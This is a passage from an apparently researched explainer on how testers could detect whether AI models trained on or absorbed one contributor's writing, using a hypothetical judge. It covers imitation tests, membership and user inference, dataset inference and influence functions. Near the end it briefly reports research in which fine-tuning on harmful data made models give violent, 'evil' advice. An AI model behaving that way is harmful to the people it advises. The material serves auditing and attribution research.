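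2. Brandt and Adler decide the disputes in private, noting each consideration as it occurs to them. A few weeks later they decide some of them again. The tester keeps 100 disputes on which they disagree.
3. The tester puts each dispute to the model in a fresh conversation, with no web access and no memory of earlier ones. The prompts ask for a decision with no name, as a judge sympathetic to tenants, as Brandt, and as Adler. Two more prompts leave out the names but include five rulings by one of the judges.
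4. An editor who does not know where each answer came from reduces it to a fixed form that lists the verdict, the considerations in order, and the one that decided the case.
5. The tester scores the forms against those of both judges, then changes one fact in each dispute and repeats the exercise.

The invented figures below show how the results might look. The judges disagree on every dispute, so a verdict can match at most one of them.

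| Prompt | Verdicts matching Brandt | Verdicts matching Adler |
|---|---|---|
| No name | 52 | 48 |
| A judge sympathetic to tenants | 61 | 39 |
| Brandt | 70 | 30 |
| Adler | 45 | 55 |
| Five of Brandt's rulings | 78 | 22 |
| Five of Adler's rulings | 27 | 73 |

The prompt with no name shows how often the model would agree with Brandt anyway. Without that prompt, a tester could mistake ordinary legal competence for imitation. The prompt about a sympathetic judge is the demographic baseline, and here it accounts for half of the improvement that Brandt's name produces. The prompt with Adler's name shows that not just any judge's name makes the model more generous to tenants. If Adler's name had also produced 70 matches with Brandt, Brandt's name would have contributed nothing specific to him.

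Brandt's own consistency sets the upper limit on how well a model can match him. If he repeats 88 of his 100 verdicts, using his name closes a third of the gap between the sympathetic judge's score and his own, (70 − 61) / (88 − 61). But chance typically shifts each of these counts by about five, so the nine extra verdicts could be luck. A serious test would need several hundred disputes on which the judges disagree.

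The form for each dispute can provide more evidence than the verdict. A model that knows only Brandt's reputation might always find for the tenant and always put hardship first. To reason like him, it would also have to set hardship aside when he does. A tester can also change a fact, such as who is responsible for the boiler, and see whether the model asked to imitate Brandt changes its verdict in the same cases as he does.

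Reducing answers to a form prevents the model from scoring well just by copying Brandt's phrases. The editor should preferably be a person, or at least a model unrelated to the one being tested, given what happened with Sawant's AI judge. If software can still match the forms to Brandt's emails on other subjects, some of his wording has survived.

Results from the prompts that include rulings are the easiest to misread. When a prompt contains samples, success is no evidence of what the developer trained on, because a model never trained on Brandt's work could match the same 78 verdicts. This also limits what most of the studies above can show about absorption, since the style benchmarks, the twins and Gu and colleagues' tests all put information about the person into the prompt.

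Prompts that include Brandt's rulings help explain why a model fails when given only his name. If the model matched only 52 of his verdicts even with the rulings in the prompt, the disputes would be too hard for it or his reasoning too irregular to learn from five examples. A failure with his name alone would then mean very little. If the model does well with the rulings but no better than the baseline with his name, the likelier explanation is that it cannot connect his name to his way of deciding cases. It might never have trained on his rulings, or the developer might have removed his name from them. The tester should count refusals to imitate a living judge separately, as missing answers.

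Success with the name alone shows that the model can imitate Brandt. As with recognition, only a comparison with a reference model trained without his rulings can show how much they contributed. The same comparison is needed when the prompt doesn't name him. If the model agreed with Brandt on 52 disputes, which looks like chance, and the reference model agreed with him on only 40, his rulings would have changed how the model decides cases even for people who have never heard of him.

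## Can membership tests be raised from a document to a person?

The best membership tests, which check whether a given text was in a model's training data, also rely on reference models. They need only some texts and the probabilities the model assigns to them, so the model doesn't have to imitate or name anyone. But Brandt has written hundreds of rulings, and he may want to know whether a developer used any of them, including ones he no longer has. For that he needs a test for a person rather than for a document.

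### Why a raw probability is not enough

The simplest membership test classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it is low, but the loss may be low only because the text is easy to predict. Any model that has read a few tribunal rulings can easily predict "The application is dismissed". A paragraph about the faulty pump in one tenant's boiler is hard to predict even for a model that trained on it.

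A reference model corrects for how predictable a text is in general. In an invented example, a stock sentence has a log-probability of −4 under both the tested model and the reference model, while a paragraph has −210 under the tested model and −225 under the reference. The stock sentence is more probable than the paragraph under both models, but only the paragraph is more probable under the tested model than under the reference. The difference is 15 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and each nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

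Some tests estimate a text's difficulty without a second model. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes two. One compares the model's loss on the text with the text's size after zlib compression. The other, Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities.

### A score for one person

Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, extended the reference-model test to people. In user inference, the tester uses a few samples of someone's writing, which need not have been in the training data, to test whether a developer fine-tuned a model on anything by that person.

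Ideally, the tester would train many models with the person's data and many without it, then see which group the tested model resembles. That costs too much for large models, so Kandpal and colleagues substituted an easier question: do the samples look more like text from the tested model or text from the reference model? For a choice between two fully specified distributions, a standard result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma says that the ratio of the two probabilities gives the highest true-positive rate at any false-positive rate. If the samples are independent, the log of this ratio is a sum with one term per sample. Dividing by the number of samples, m, makes people with different amounts of writing comparable:

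Score = (1/m) × Σ ln [ p_target(xᵢ) / p_ref(xᵢ) ]

If three new rulings by Brandt are 12, 3 and 9 nats more probable under the tested model, his score is the average, 8. The lemma guarantees the best test only for the substitute question, so the score may not be the best test of whether the developer used his data.

The score is closely related to counterfactual influence. If the reference model had trained on everything except Brandt's rulings, the average score would estimate his influence on how well the model predicts his new writing. But Kandpal and colleagues used the pretrained model before fine-tuning as the reference, so the score also includes whatever the model learned from everyone else in the fine-tuning set. If Brandt's colleagues score about 7 even though the developer did not use their rulings, his score of 8 is only weak evidence that the developer used his.

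### Two bounds on the score

Kandpal and colleagues also worked out what the score should depend on. Let P be the distribution of texts the person writes, Q the distribution of everyone else's texts, and α the person's share of the fine-tuning data. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the tested model has learned the combined distribution, αP + (1 − α)Q, perfectly, and that the reference model has learned Q perfectly. The average score over the person's texts then lies between two bounds:

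ln α + KL(P‖Q) < average score ≤ α × χ²(P‖Q)

KL and χ² measure how much the person's writing differs from everyone else's. Let r be a text's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. KL is the average of ln r over the person's texts, and χ² is the average of r over the same texts, minus 1.

Both bounds follow from the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is 1 − α + αr for any text. Dropping the 1 − α leaves a smaller quantity, αr, whose logarithm is ln α + ln r. Averaging that logarithm gives the lower bound. The upper bound holds because ln(1 + t) is never more than t, with t equal to α(r − 1).

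If Brandt supplied one millionth of the data, ln α is −13.8. The lower bound is then positive only if KL exceeds 13.8 nats, so his texts must typically be more than a million times as probable coming from him as from everyone else. If he supplied one hundredth, ln α is −4.6, and they need only be more than a hundred times as probable.

A factor of a million is less demanding than it sounds, because it applies to a whole text. Spread over a ruling of 500 tokens, 13.8 nats is less than 0.03 nats per token, so each token needs to be only about 3% more probable. Anyone with distinctive habits of wording could probably exceed that. With short texts the share matters much more. Suppose Brandt writes brief notes, each 1,000 times as probable from him as from others, so that KL is 6.9:

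| Brandt's share of the data | Lower bound (nats) | Upper bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| One millionth | −6.9 | 0.001 |

In the first case, the score must be clearly positive. In the second, the negative lower bound is uninformative, but the upper bound is so low that there is almost nothing to detect.

Real models fall well short of this ideal. A perfect model of the combined distribution would identify Brandt as the probable author from the first few sentences of a ruling, then predict the rest as he would write it. A real model has limited capacity and must infer his habits from a finite number of rulings, each of which it may see only once. Learning those habits also barely lowers its average loss. If it lowered the loss on each of his texts by 30 nats, and his texts were one in a million, the average loss per text would fall by only 0.00003 nats. Reference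 models are imperfect too, and may differ from the tested model in ways unrelated to him. The proposition is therefore more useful for explaining why people who supply a lot of data or write unusually are easy to detect than for predicting anyone's score.

### Results on emails, news and Reddit

Kandpal and colleagues tested the method on GPT-Neo, a family of small models now long out of date. They fine-tuned the models on some people's texts, excluded other people entirely, and reserved a tenth of each person's texts for the test. For news articles, they treated each website as a person.

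| Fine-tuning data | People or websites | Texts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron company emails | 136 | 91,000 | 88% |
| CC News articles | 2,839 | 660,000 | 66% |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 | 1,002,000 | 56% |

The order fits the proposition, since each Enron employee supplied a larger share of the data, and emails contain names, addresses and signatures that set their senders apart. But even the Enron result is weaker than it looks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test found only 4.4% of the senders whose emails the researchers had used. At 5%, it found 27.9%.

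More samples helped modestly. On CC News, AUROC rose from 62.0% with one article per website to 68.1% with 50. On Enron, a single email already gave 73.2%. A model ten times larger did no better on CC News (65.3% against 65.8%). About 11% of the news articles had exact duplicates from the same website, so some samples meant to be unseen were copies of training texts. Removing duplicates lowered AUROC from 65.7% to 59.1%.

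The finding most relevant to absorption is that a model can overfit to people as well as to their documents. A model normally overfits when its loss keeps falling on the documents it trains on but rises on new ones. Kandpal and colleagues measured loss only on new documents, and separated those by people in the training data from those by people outside it. As fine-tuning went on, loss kept falling for the people in the training data and rose for everyone else. The rank correlation between this gap and the test's success was at least 99.4% on all three datasets. The gap also appeared early, and on CC News the test reached 95% of its final AUROC after 5% of the fine-tuning.

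To see what makes a person easy to detect, the researchers created canaries, artificial users made by inserting one fixed phrase into every text by a real user. A phrase of five tokens raised AUROC on CC News from 63% to 69%, and one of ten tokens raised it on Reddit from 56% to 65%. When they varied the number of documents per canary on CC News, AUROC fell from 77% with 100 documents to nearly chance with five. If a developer fine-tunes on texts by thousands of people and includes only five of Brandt's rulings, this test would probably miss him.

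### Pretraining data

Pretraining is harder to test because each person's share of the data is much smaller and the model usually trains on a text only once or a few times. Early studies still reported success, often on the benchmark WikiMIA, which uses old Wikipedia articles as members and articles written after the model's training as non-members.

Maini and colleagues showed that Min-K% was mostly detecting an article's date. It had an AUROC of about 70% on WikiMIA, but about 50% when the members and non-members came from the same period. When they replaced the members with older articles that the model had never trained on, the AUROC was still about 70%. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a simpler demonstration, in which a classifier separated the two sets well from the text alone, without querying the model.

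Better comparison sets have given much lower scores. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built one from the public training data of the OLMo 2 models. They matched members and non-members by vocabulary, and by date and quality where they could, and removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. A classifier given only the words then did no better than guessing. Of the 18 membership tests they tried, the two best, one of which was the simple zlib test, averaged 68% across all stages of training. The zlib test averaged 59% on pretraining data. When they deliberately mismatched the two sets, some scores changed by as much as 42 points.

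These tests might be failing because they use crude measures of difficulty, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one that needs much more computation. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, trains many reference models, some with a given text and some without, and checks which group the tested model's loss resembles. This is close to measuring one document's counterfactual influence directly. They trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters each. AUROC stayed below 70% for models that saw each text once and trained on the amount of text considered optimal for their size. It reached 70% only when they changed the amount of text or repeated it. When they trained one small model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it, AUROC rose from 62.0% to 74.4%.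 The weak evidence therefore seems to come from the way developers usually train models as well as from the tests.

A strong attack can also look more reliable than it is. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's precision fell from nearly perfect to much lower when members were rare and the models were trained with methods that limit overfitting. It recommends using the scores to rank texts rather than to label a few as certain members.

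Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, asked how many copies of a sentence a model must see before its loss shows any trace of them. A public index gives exact counts of the copies in the training data of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models. For sentences from the middle of six classic novels, a test based on loss had an AUROC of 60%, and it did no better on sentences with hundreds of copies than on those with fewer than ten. For famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, the AUROC was 83%. But there were only 12 such lines, and they are common in every large collection, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the copies from the effect of whatever else makes a line famous.

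Nik Khah then gave the same 747 sentences to models from both families and checked whether a sentence was easier to predict for the family that had seen it more often in training. Within each novel it was, but only slightly, with a rank correlation of about −0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

Most of Brandt's rulings probably exist in only a few copies, so evidence from any one sentence would be weak. The study used short sentences and models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the largest model showed some signs of memorizing more. Today's leading models may therefore retain more of an ordinary text, but outsiders don't have the training data to check.

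Testers with access to a model's weights can use its internal activations and attention patterns as well as its probabilities. *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained on these internal signals and reports an average AUROC of 85%. However, its benchmarks include WikiMIA and a similar set of books, where members and non-members can largely be told apart by date. Until someone repeats the test on sets like those of Shi and colleagues, it is hard to say how much of the 85% comes from membership.

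### Stronger tests for fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning sets are smaller than pretraining sets, and developers often train on them several times, so each text leaves a stronger trace. Membership tests on fine-tuned models improved considerably in 2026.

In January 2026, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski proposed a membership test that looks only at the tokens a model predicts wrongly (*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*). When a fine-tuned model gets a token right, its pretrained version usually does too, so comparing the two shows little. When it gets a token wrong, fine-tuning on that text may still have made the correct token more likely. The test adds up the increases in log-probability at these positions and divides them by the sum of the decreases. On GPT-2 with Wikipedia text, AUROC was 98%, and the test found 66.3% of members at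 a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method.

The test's success depended heavily on the training method. On one set of news articles, it found 82.6% of members after full fine-tuning of GPT-2 but only 1.5% after LoRA, again at a false-positive rate of 1%. For the larger Llama-2, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. A negative result from a LoRA model is therefore weak evidence that the developer did not use a contributor's text.

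*Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues, April 2026) replaced hand-designed scores with a learned one. Because the researchers knew which texts they had used for fine-tuning, they could create as many labelled examples as they wanted. They fine-tuned ten models on three collections each and trained a small classifier on how each model's predictions differed from those of its pretrained version. On seven models not used in training, the classifier's AUROC averaged 90.8%. It was between 93.6% and 97.2% on three models with quite different architectures, which suggests that the trace of memorization comes from the training objective rather than from a particular architecture. The classifier relied far more on comparisons with the pretrained version than on either model's output alone.

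Both methods test for specific documents, and the tester must already have the exact text. Their success shows that fine-tuned models retain documents well, but the methods may not improve detection as much on new samples from the same person. Running the learned classifier on the texts that Kandpal and colleagues reserved could test this.

### Pooling many documents

Contributors usually have many documents, and a signal too weak to classify one document can be clear across a thousand. Suppose membership shifts a text's score by a tenth of the standard deviation between texts. A test of single texts would have an AUROC of about 53%, but the average score of 1,000 members would differ from that of 1,000 non-members by more than twice the difference chance typically produces.

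In the version of dataset inference by Maini and colleagues, an author suspects that a developer trained on a set of published texts. The author also has private texts of the same kind, such as unpublished drafts.

1. The tester divides both sets in half and runs many membership tests on every text.
2. On the first halves, a simple linear model learns how much weight to give each test, because different tests work on different kinds of text.
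3. On the second halves, the tester combines the scores with those weights and checks statistically whether the suspect texts look more like members than the private ones.

Maini and colleagues tested this on Pythia models and the subsets of the models' training data. The method distinguished training texts from held-out texts in every subset, at a lenient significance threshold of 0.1, and gave no false positives when both sets were held out. About 1,000 passages were enough. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) applies the same procedure at two levels, treating passages as the units of a document and documents as the units of a collection.

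Pooling also magnifies every other difference between the two sets. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a model on 450. They then ran dataset inference on posts left out of training, using other left-out posts as the private set. The test wrongly identified the first group as training data, with p-values of 0.002 or lower. Each post has its own subject and vocabulary, so even a random split left enough difference to cause a false positive.

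They solved this by generating the comparison texts with a second model trained on the blogger's writing. This model completed short passages, so every real ending had an artificial counterpart with the same opening. One classifier tried to tell real endings from artificial ones using only the text, and another could also use the membership scores. Only an improvement from the membership scores counted as evidence that the model had trained on the posts. The p-value was 0.01 for posts the model had trained on and 0.13 for posts it had not, so the test was correct in both cases. The experiment covered only one blogger and one small model, but it is the closest of these dataset inference experiments to a contributor's situation.

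Dataset inference and user inference detect almost opposite things. A model that has learned how Brandt writes in general will be better at predicting both his published rulings and his unpublished drafts. Dataset inference compares the two, so this general knowledge largely cancels out, leaving memory of particular documents. User inference uses only fresh texts, so it depends on what carries over from one document to another. Dataset inference is therefore the better test of whether a developer used a contributor's archive, but testing whether the model absorbed something about the contributor requires user inference. Some researchers doubt that either kind of test can prove that a developer used particular data.

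### When only text is available

All of these methods need token probabilities or more, which most commercial models no longer provide. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses text alone. The researchers gave a model the opening of a document, sampled many continuations, and measured how much of the real ending appeared in them. On WikiMIA, AUROC was at most 64% for versions of GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o was harder to test. The method depends on the model reproducing phrases from a document, so it is unlikely to work with fresh samples of a person's writing.

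Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, test whether a model has learned about a particular person. They give the model a name and a few clues, question it in several ways borrowed from investigative interviewing, and have a classifier decide based on how similar the answers are. AUROC reached 97% for people. However, the method tests for facts about a person, which the model could have learned from newspaper reports.

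### What a high score reflects

User inference comes closest to testing for absorption, but its score adds up every token in a text. The model may predict a new ruling by Brandt more easily because it has learned the name of his tribunal, the landlords who often appear there, the subject of his cases, or the way he signs off. In the canary experiments, a repeated phrase of five or ten tokens was enough to raise the score noticeably.

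Reasoning style affects relatively few tokens. Suppose, using invented figures, that fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a new 1,000-token ruling by 40 nats, and that the ruling turns to a new consideration at five points. If the model now gives each turn 1.5 times the probability it did before, that adds 5 × ln 1.5, or about 2 nats. The other 38 would come from wording, names and subject matter. The size of the total increase is therefore no evidence of whether the model absorbed Brandt's reasoning, because random variation in the other tokens could easily hide a difference of 2 nats.

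### Rewriting the samples

A tester could try to isolate Brandt's reasoning by paraphrasing the rulings and checking whether the score stays high, but the rewriting itself can change the score. Nik Khah changed one word in each of 92 sentences from novels and found that the models predicted the originals better by about 0.4 nats per token, roughly the same whether a sentence had appeared once or a hundred times. The models favored the author's choice of word even without a detectable memory of the sentence. Zhao and colleagues found that a classifier could tell GPT-4's paraphrases from the originals with an AUROC of 99%, partly because words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" were much more common in the paraphrases. A tester should therefore compare rewritten texts only with other rewritten texts.

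The paired rulings suggested earlier for recognition tests would work here too. For each of several hundred new disputes, an editor writes one neutral ruling that follows Brandt's order and emphasis (version B) and one that follows Adler's (version A), using the same sentences as far as possible. The tester then computes how much more fine-tuning helped with B than with A:

Difference = [ln p_target(B) − ln p_ref(B)] − [ln p_target(A) − ln p_ref(A)]

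Here are invented log-probabilities for one dispute:

| Version | Tested model | Reference model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: Brandt's reasoning | −610 | −640 | 30 |
| A: Adler's reasoning | −622 | −645 | 23 |

Both versions gained, perhaps because the tested model has read more about tenancy law. The 7-nat difference between their gains depends on how the ruling is reasoned. One dispute is weak evidence, but if the differences average 7 nats over 100 disputes, with a standard deviation of 20, chance would typically shift the average by only about 2. The tester could reduce the noise further by scoring only the sentences that introduce a new consideration.

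The choice of reference matters more here than in ordinary user inference. If the reference is the pretrained model, the tested model might have learned to begin with hardship from any judge's tenancy rulings. A better reference would be a copy of that pretrained model fine-tuned on an equal number of rulings by other judges in Brandt's tribunal. Only the developer, or someone with open weights and the training data, could make that comparison.

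Before trusting the result, the tester should check that the editor removed Brandt's wording. One way is to shuffle the sentences within each version and train a classifier on the words alone. If the classifier can still tell B from A on disputes it has not seen, the versions differ in more than the order of their considerations, and the editor has to revise them.

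## Can influence functions and internal features trace a behaviour to one contributor?

Influence functions estimate how much each training document contributed to a particular model behaviour, whereas membership tests check whether a developer trained on a person's texts. A developer could use an influence function to look for the rulings that make a model address hardship before it addresses the lease. The calculation requires the model's weights and training data, so few people outside the developer can do it.

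### How an influence function works

An influence function estimates how retraining without a document would change a model, using gradients computed from the finished model alone. The gradient of a quantity lists, for each weight, how fast the quantity rises as that weight increases. Let n be the number of training examples, ∇L(z) the gradient of the loss on example z, and ∇φ the gradient of the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer.

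1. If training has reached the lowest possible average loss, the gradients of all n examples cancel out.
2. Removing z upsets this balance, and the weights must move until the remaining gradients cancel again.
3. How far they move depends on the curvature matrix, H (the Hessian), which records how quickly the gradient of the average loss changes as the weights change. The weights shift by approximately (1/n) × H⁻¹∇L(z).
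4. Multiplying this shift by ∇φ gives the change in the behaviour.

Influence is the behaviour with the document minus the behaviour without it, so the sign flips:

Influence(z, φ) ≈ −(1/n) × ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

An invented model has a single weight and 100 training examples. The gradient of the loss on one of Brandt's rulings is −0.6, the gradient of the behaviour is 0.5, and the curvature is 2. Removing the ruling shifts the weight by −0.6 / (2 × 100), or −0.003, so the ruling's influence on the behaviour is 0.0015. If the curvature were only 0.02, the influence would be 0.15. In a flat direction, changing the weights barely raises the loss on the other examples, so one document can move the weights a long way.

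The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that H curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Researchers can repair the matrix by adding a small constant to it, but the formula then estimates something slightly different. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) interprets the score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence a little more weight, not as a direct prediction of what retraining would do.

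### Approximations for large models

Even a small language model has around 100 million weights, so its curvature matrix would have about 10 quadrillion entries, too many to store or invert. Practical methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

Gradient similarity compares the gradient of the training example directly with the gradient of the behaviour. This takes little compute but doesn't account for curvature, so it gives the same weight to steep and flat directions.

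TrackStar first compresses every gradient into a much shorter list of numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients. It then finds the directions that are common across the training examples and test questions, and scales them down so that they don't dominate the score.

K-FAC approximates the curvature one layer at a time. A layer's gradient is the product of the values entering the layer and the error signal coming back from its output. K-FAC assumes that these vary independently, which lets it replace one large matrix with two small ones. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the full matrix would have about 348 billion entries, while the two small ones have about 1.2 million together. A variant, EK-FAC, corrects part of the approximation error with another pass through the data.

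Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, traces each example's effect back through every step of training, so it does not assume that training reached a minimum of the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC out of their comparison because it scales poorly to many questions.

The choice of attribution method can change which documents appear to matter. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, internal states, text embeddings or word overlap. Those using the same kind of information agreed moderately about which documents mattered, but agreement between different kinds was low and depended on the task. A claim that Brandt ranks high among the sources of a behaviour should therefore hold under more than one method.

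### From a document to a person

The obvious way to extend the score to a contributor, C, is to add up the influence of everything they wrote:

Influence(C, φ) ≈ Σ Influence(z, φ), over all documents z by C

Many implementations divide each gradient by its length so that a few extreme examples don't dominate the ranking. The resulting scores measure similarity and no longer estimate a change in behaviour, so one person's total influence has to be summed from scores computed without this division.

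The sum can also understate a contributor's influence, because each estimate in it measures the effect of removing one document while keeping all the others. Suppose a model learns a single number, the importance that tribunals give to hardship, by averaging over 100 rulings. Brandt wrote 50 of them, each with a value of 0.8, and his colleagues wrote 50 with a value of 0.4, so the model learns 0.6. Removing one of Brandt's rulings lowers this by about 0.002, so the sum for his 50 rulings is about 0.1. But removing all 50 lowers the average to 0.4, a drop of 0.2, which is twice the sum's estimate.

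In this simple model, the shortfall equals Brandt's share of the data, so it would hardly matter in pretraining. But in a neural network, documents can interact even when his share is small. One ruling might show Brandt favouring a tenant in hardship, and another might show him setting hardship aside because the tenant had savings. The network may need both rulings to learn when he makes the exception. Removing either one would then prevent it from learning this, and adding the two estimates would count the same effect twice.

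### Do influential examples carry the property?

Until recently, researchers mostly judged influence functions by reading the top-ranked examples and deciding whether they looked relevant. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on properties whose source they had verified. They searched the training data for every sentence with a given property, then trained one model on all the data and another on the data without those sentences. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences were its source, and a good influence function should find them.

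The researchers used GPT-2-type models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. One of the four grammatical properties was the use of words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore". A model passed an item if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one. The table shows the results for this property and for word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?"

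| Training tokens | "Anymore" and similar words: all data | Property removed | Question word order: all data | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 34.0% | 18.0% | 21.8% | 12.6% |
| 130 million | 41.0% | 26.0% | 22.0% | 19.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 73.0% | 46.0% | 39.3% | 27.8% |
| 5.6 billion | 86.0% | 54.0% | 58.7% | 44.5% |

In the larger models, removing the relevant sentences lowered performance on these properties to about chance (50%) or below. Facts were harder to isolate. For example, removing the sentences that connected a city with its country, along with many that mentioned only one of them, lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points on facts with enough support in the data. Models evidently learn facts from indirect evidence as well as from explicit statements.

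For items that only the full model got right, Sindlinger and colleagues listed the ten most influential training sentences and counted how many had the property. To make the score specific, they subtracted each sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one.

| Property | Top ten sentences with the property, best method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% |
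| Question word order | up to 51% |
| "Anymore" and similar words | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | up to 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | up to 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. A simple search for shared words found sentences with the right reflexive pronoun every time, far more reliably than any influence function, but it did worse on most of the other properties.

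For reflexives and words such as "anymore", the ranking did not reliably find the sentences with the property unless the influence on the incorrect sentence was subtracted. For Brandt, this suggests measuring influence on the difference between two rulings that are identical except for their reasoning, because influence on a single ruling in his style would mix the reasoning with everything else in the text.

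Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it can help a model learn that "himself" belongs with "boy". The method caused other misses. For facts, about a fifth of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", probably because dividing by gradient length gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text. The study trained each model once and scored a sample of five million sentences, so the exact percentages may change between runs.

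In October 2026, Dai and colleagues tested whether such indirect evidence contributes to learning. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that showed the phenomenon directly, took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained without them. Accuracy on new test sentences fell by 3 to 44 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The median extra drop was about 12 points, and every phenomenon showed an extra drop in all five of their small models. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points, so the effect was largely specific to each phenomenon.

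An influence function can therefore find influential groups of texts that nobody would have picked by reading. Similarly, a model could learn to put hardship first partly from hospital triage guidelines, and Brandt's rulings could affect how it answers questions about debt. A tester who scored only his tenancy rulings would miss the effect on debt answers.

### Procedures learned from many documents

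The best-known attempt to trace reasoning, rather than grammar, is *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (November 2024). Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used EK-FAC to score five million pretraining documents for two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they compared 40 questions about facts with 40 simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line between two points.

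For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of factual questions but only 7% of mathematical problems. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Influential documents for the slope problems often showed how to calculate a slope, in code or a formula, with other numbers. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others, which was not generally true of factual questions. Individual documents also had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, relative to how much information each answer contained.

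Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures from many documents rather than looking up answers. They acknowledged that their sample of the pretraining data could have missed rare documents that mattered more, and that the shared layout of the solutions explained some of the correlation. They scored only pretraining data, although the models had also been fine-tuned.

Later work supports parts of this account. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found experimentally that training on abstract, structured data before ordinary text improved the resulting models, even when it added only 0.1% to 0.3% more tokens. This makes it more plausible that models learn transferable procedures from text, but it does not confirm which documents Cohere's models learned from when they learned to calculate a slope.

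The evidence for the scores themselves is weaker. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to find fine-tuning examples that affected whether four models would decline to answer unanswerable questions, then changed 2.5% of the data and retrained the models. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but rewriting the answers changed the models' behaviour strongly, and more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did.

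The ranking picked out examples with leverage but did not reliably predict the effect of deleting them, which is what the counterfactual definition is about. Dai and colleagues had more success with deletion, as did Ruis and colleagues in a smaller fine-tuning check. One possible reason is that Dai and colleagues trained from scratch, whereas the models of Luo and colleagues may have learned to decline questions in pretraining, leaving less for a few fine-tuning examples to add.

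If a reasoning procedure comes from many documents that each have a small effect, any one judge's contribution will usually be small and hard to distinguish from estimation error.

### Choosing what to measure

An influence function estimates how training examples affect a chosen quantity φ, usually the loss on a piece of text. Using the loss makes it prone to surface matches. If the text is a ruling about a boiler, other texts about boilers may score highly because training on them makes the word "boiler" easier to predict.

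Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the loss with an internal direction, a pattern of activations that corresponds to a trait. If v is the direction and a(x) is the model's activation on text x, the behaviour becomes:

φ = v · a(x)

The rest of the calculation stays the same. The score now estimates how much each training example pushes the model towards the trait, regardless of the example's wording.

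In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence, which used a direction for "evil", traced it to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

The researchers also tested the rankings by retraining. They fine-tuned models on four collections, each half harmless examples and half harmful ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They then removed the examples each method had ranked highest and retrained. Removing those chosen by Concept Influence reduced the trait most consistently. In some cases, training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% of examples produced a more "evil" model than training on the whole collection.

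Much faster versions skip the gradients and measure how strongly a training example activates the direction. The simplest took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, against 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. It did best on a real set of assistant conversations, where a model trained on the 5% of examples the method ranked safest scored as well on following instructions as one trained on the full set, and showed much less harmful behaviour. But the method sometimes failed completely when the training data was unlike the test, for example when training on faulty mathematics made a model more malicious in general.

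To apply this to Brandt, a tester would need a direction for his reasoning. They could get one by running the paired neutral rulings through the model and subtracting the average activation on Adler's versions from the average on Brandt's. The subtraction captures anything that differs between the versions, so leftover wording would distort the direction as easily as it would a membership score. A single direction also may not be able to represent a habit of weighing considerations. "Evil" and "sycophantic" are broad traits that many texts express, and none of these experiments looked for a direction specific to one person's reasoning.

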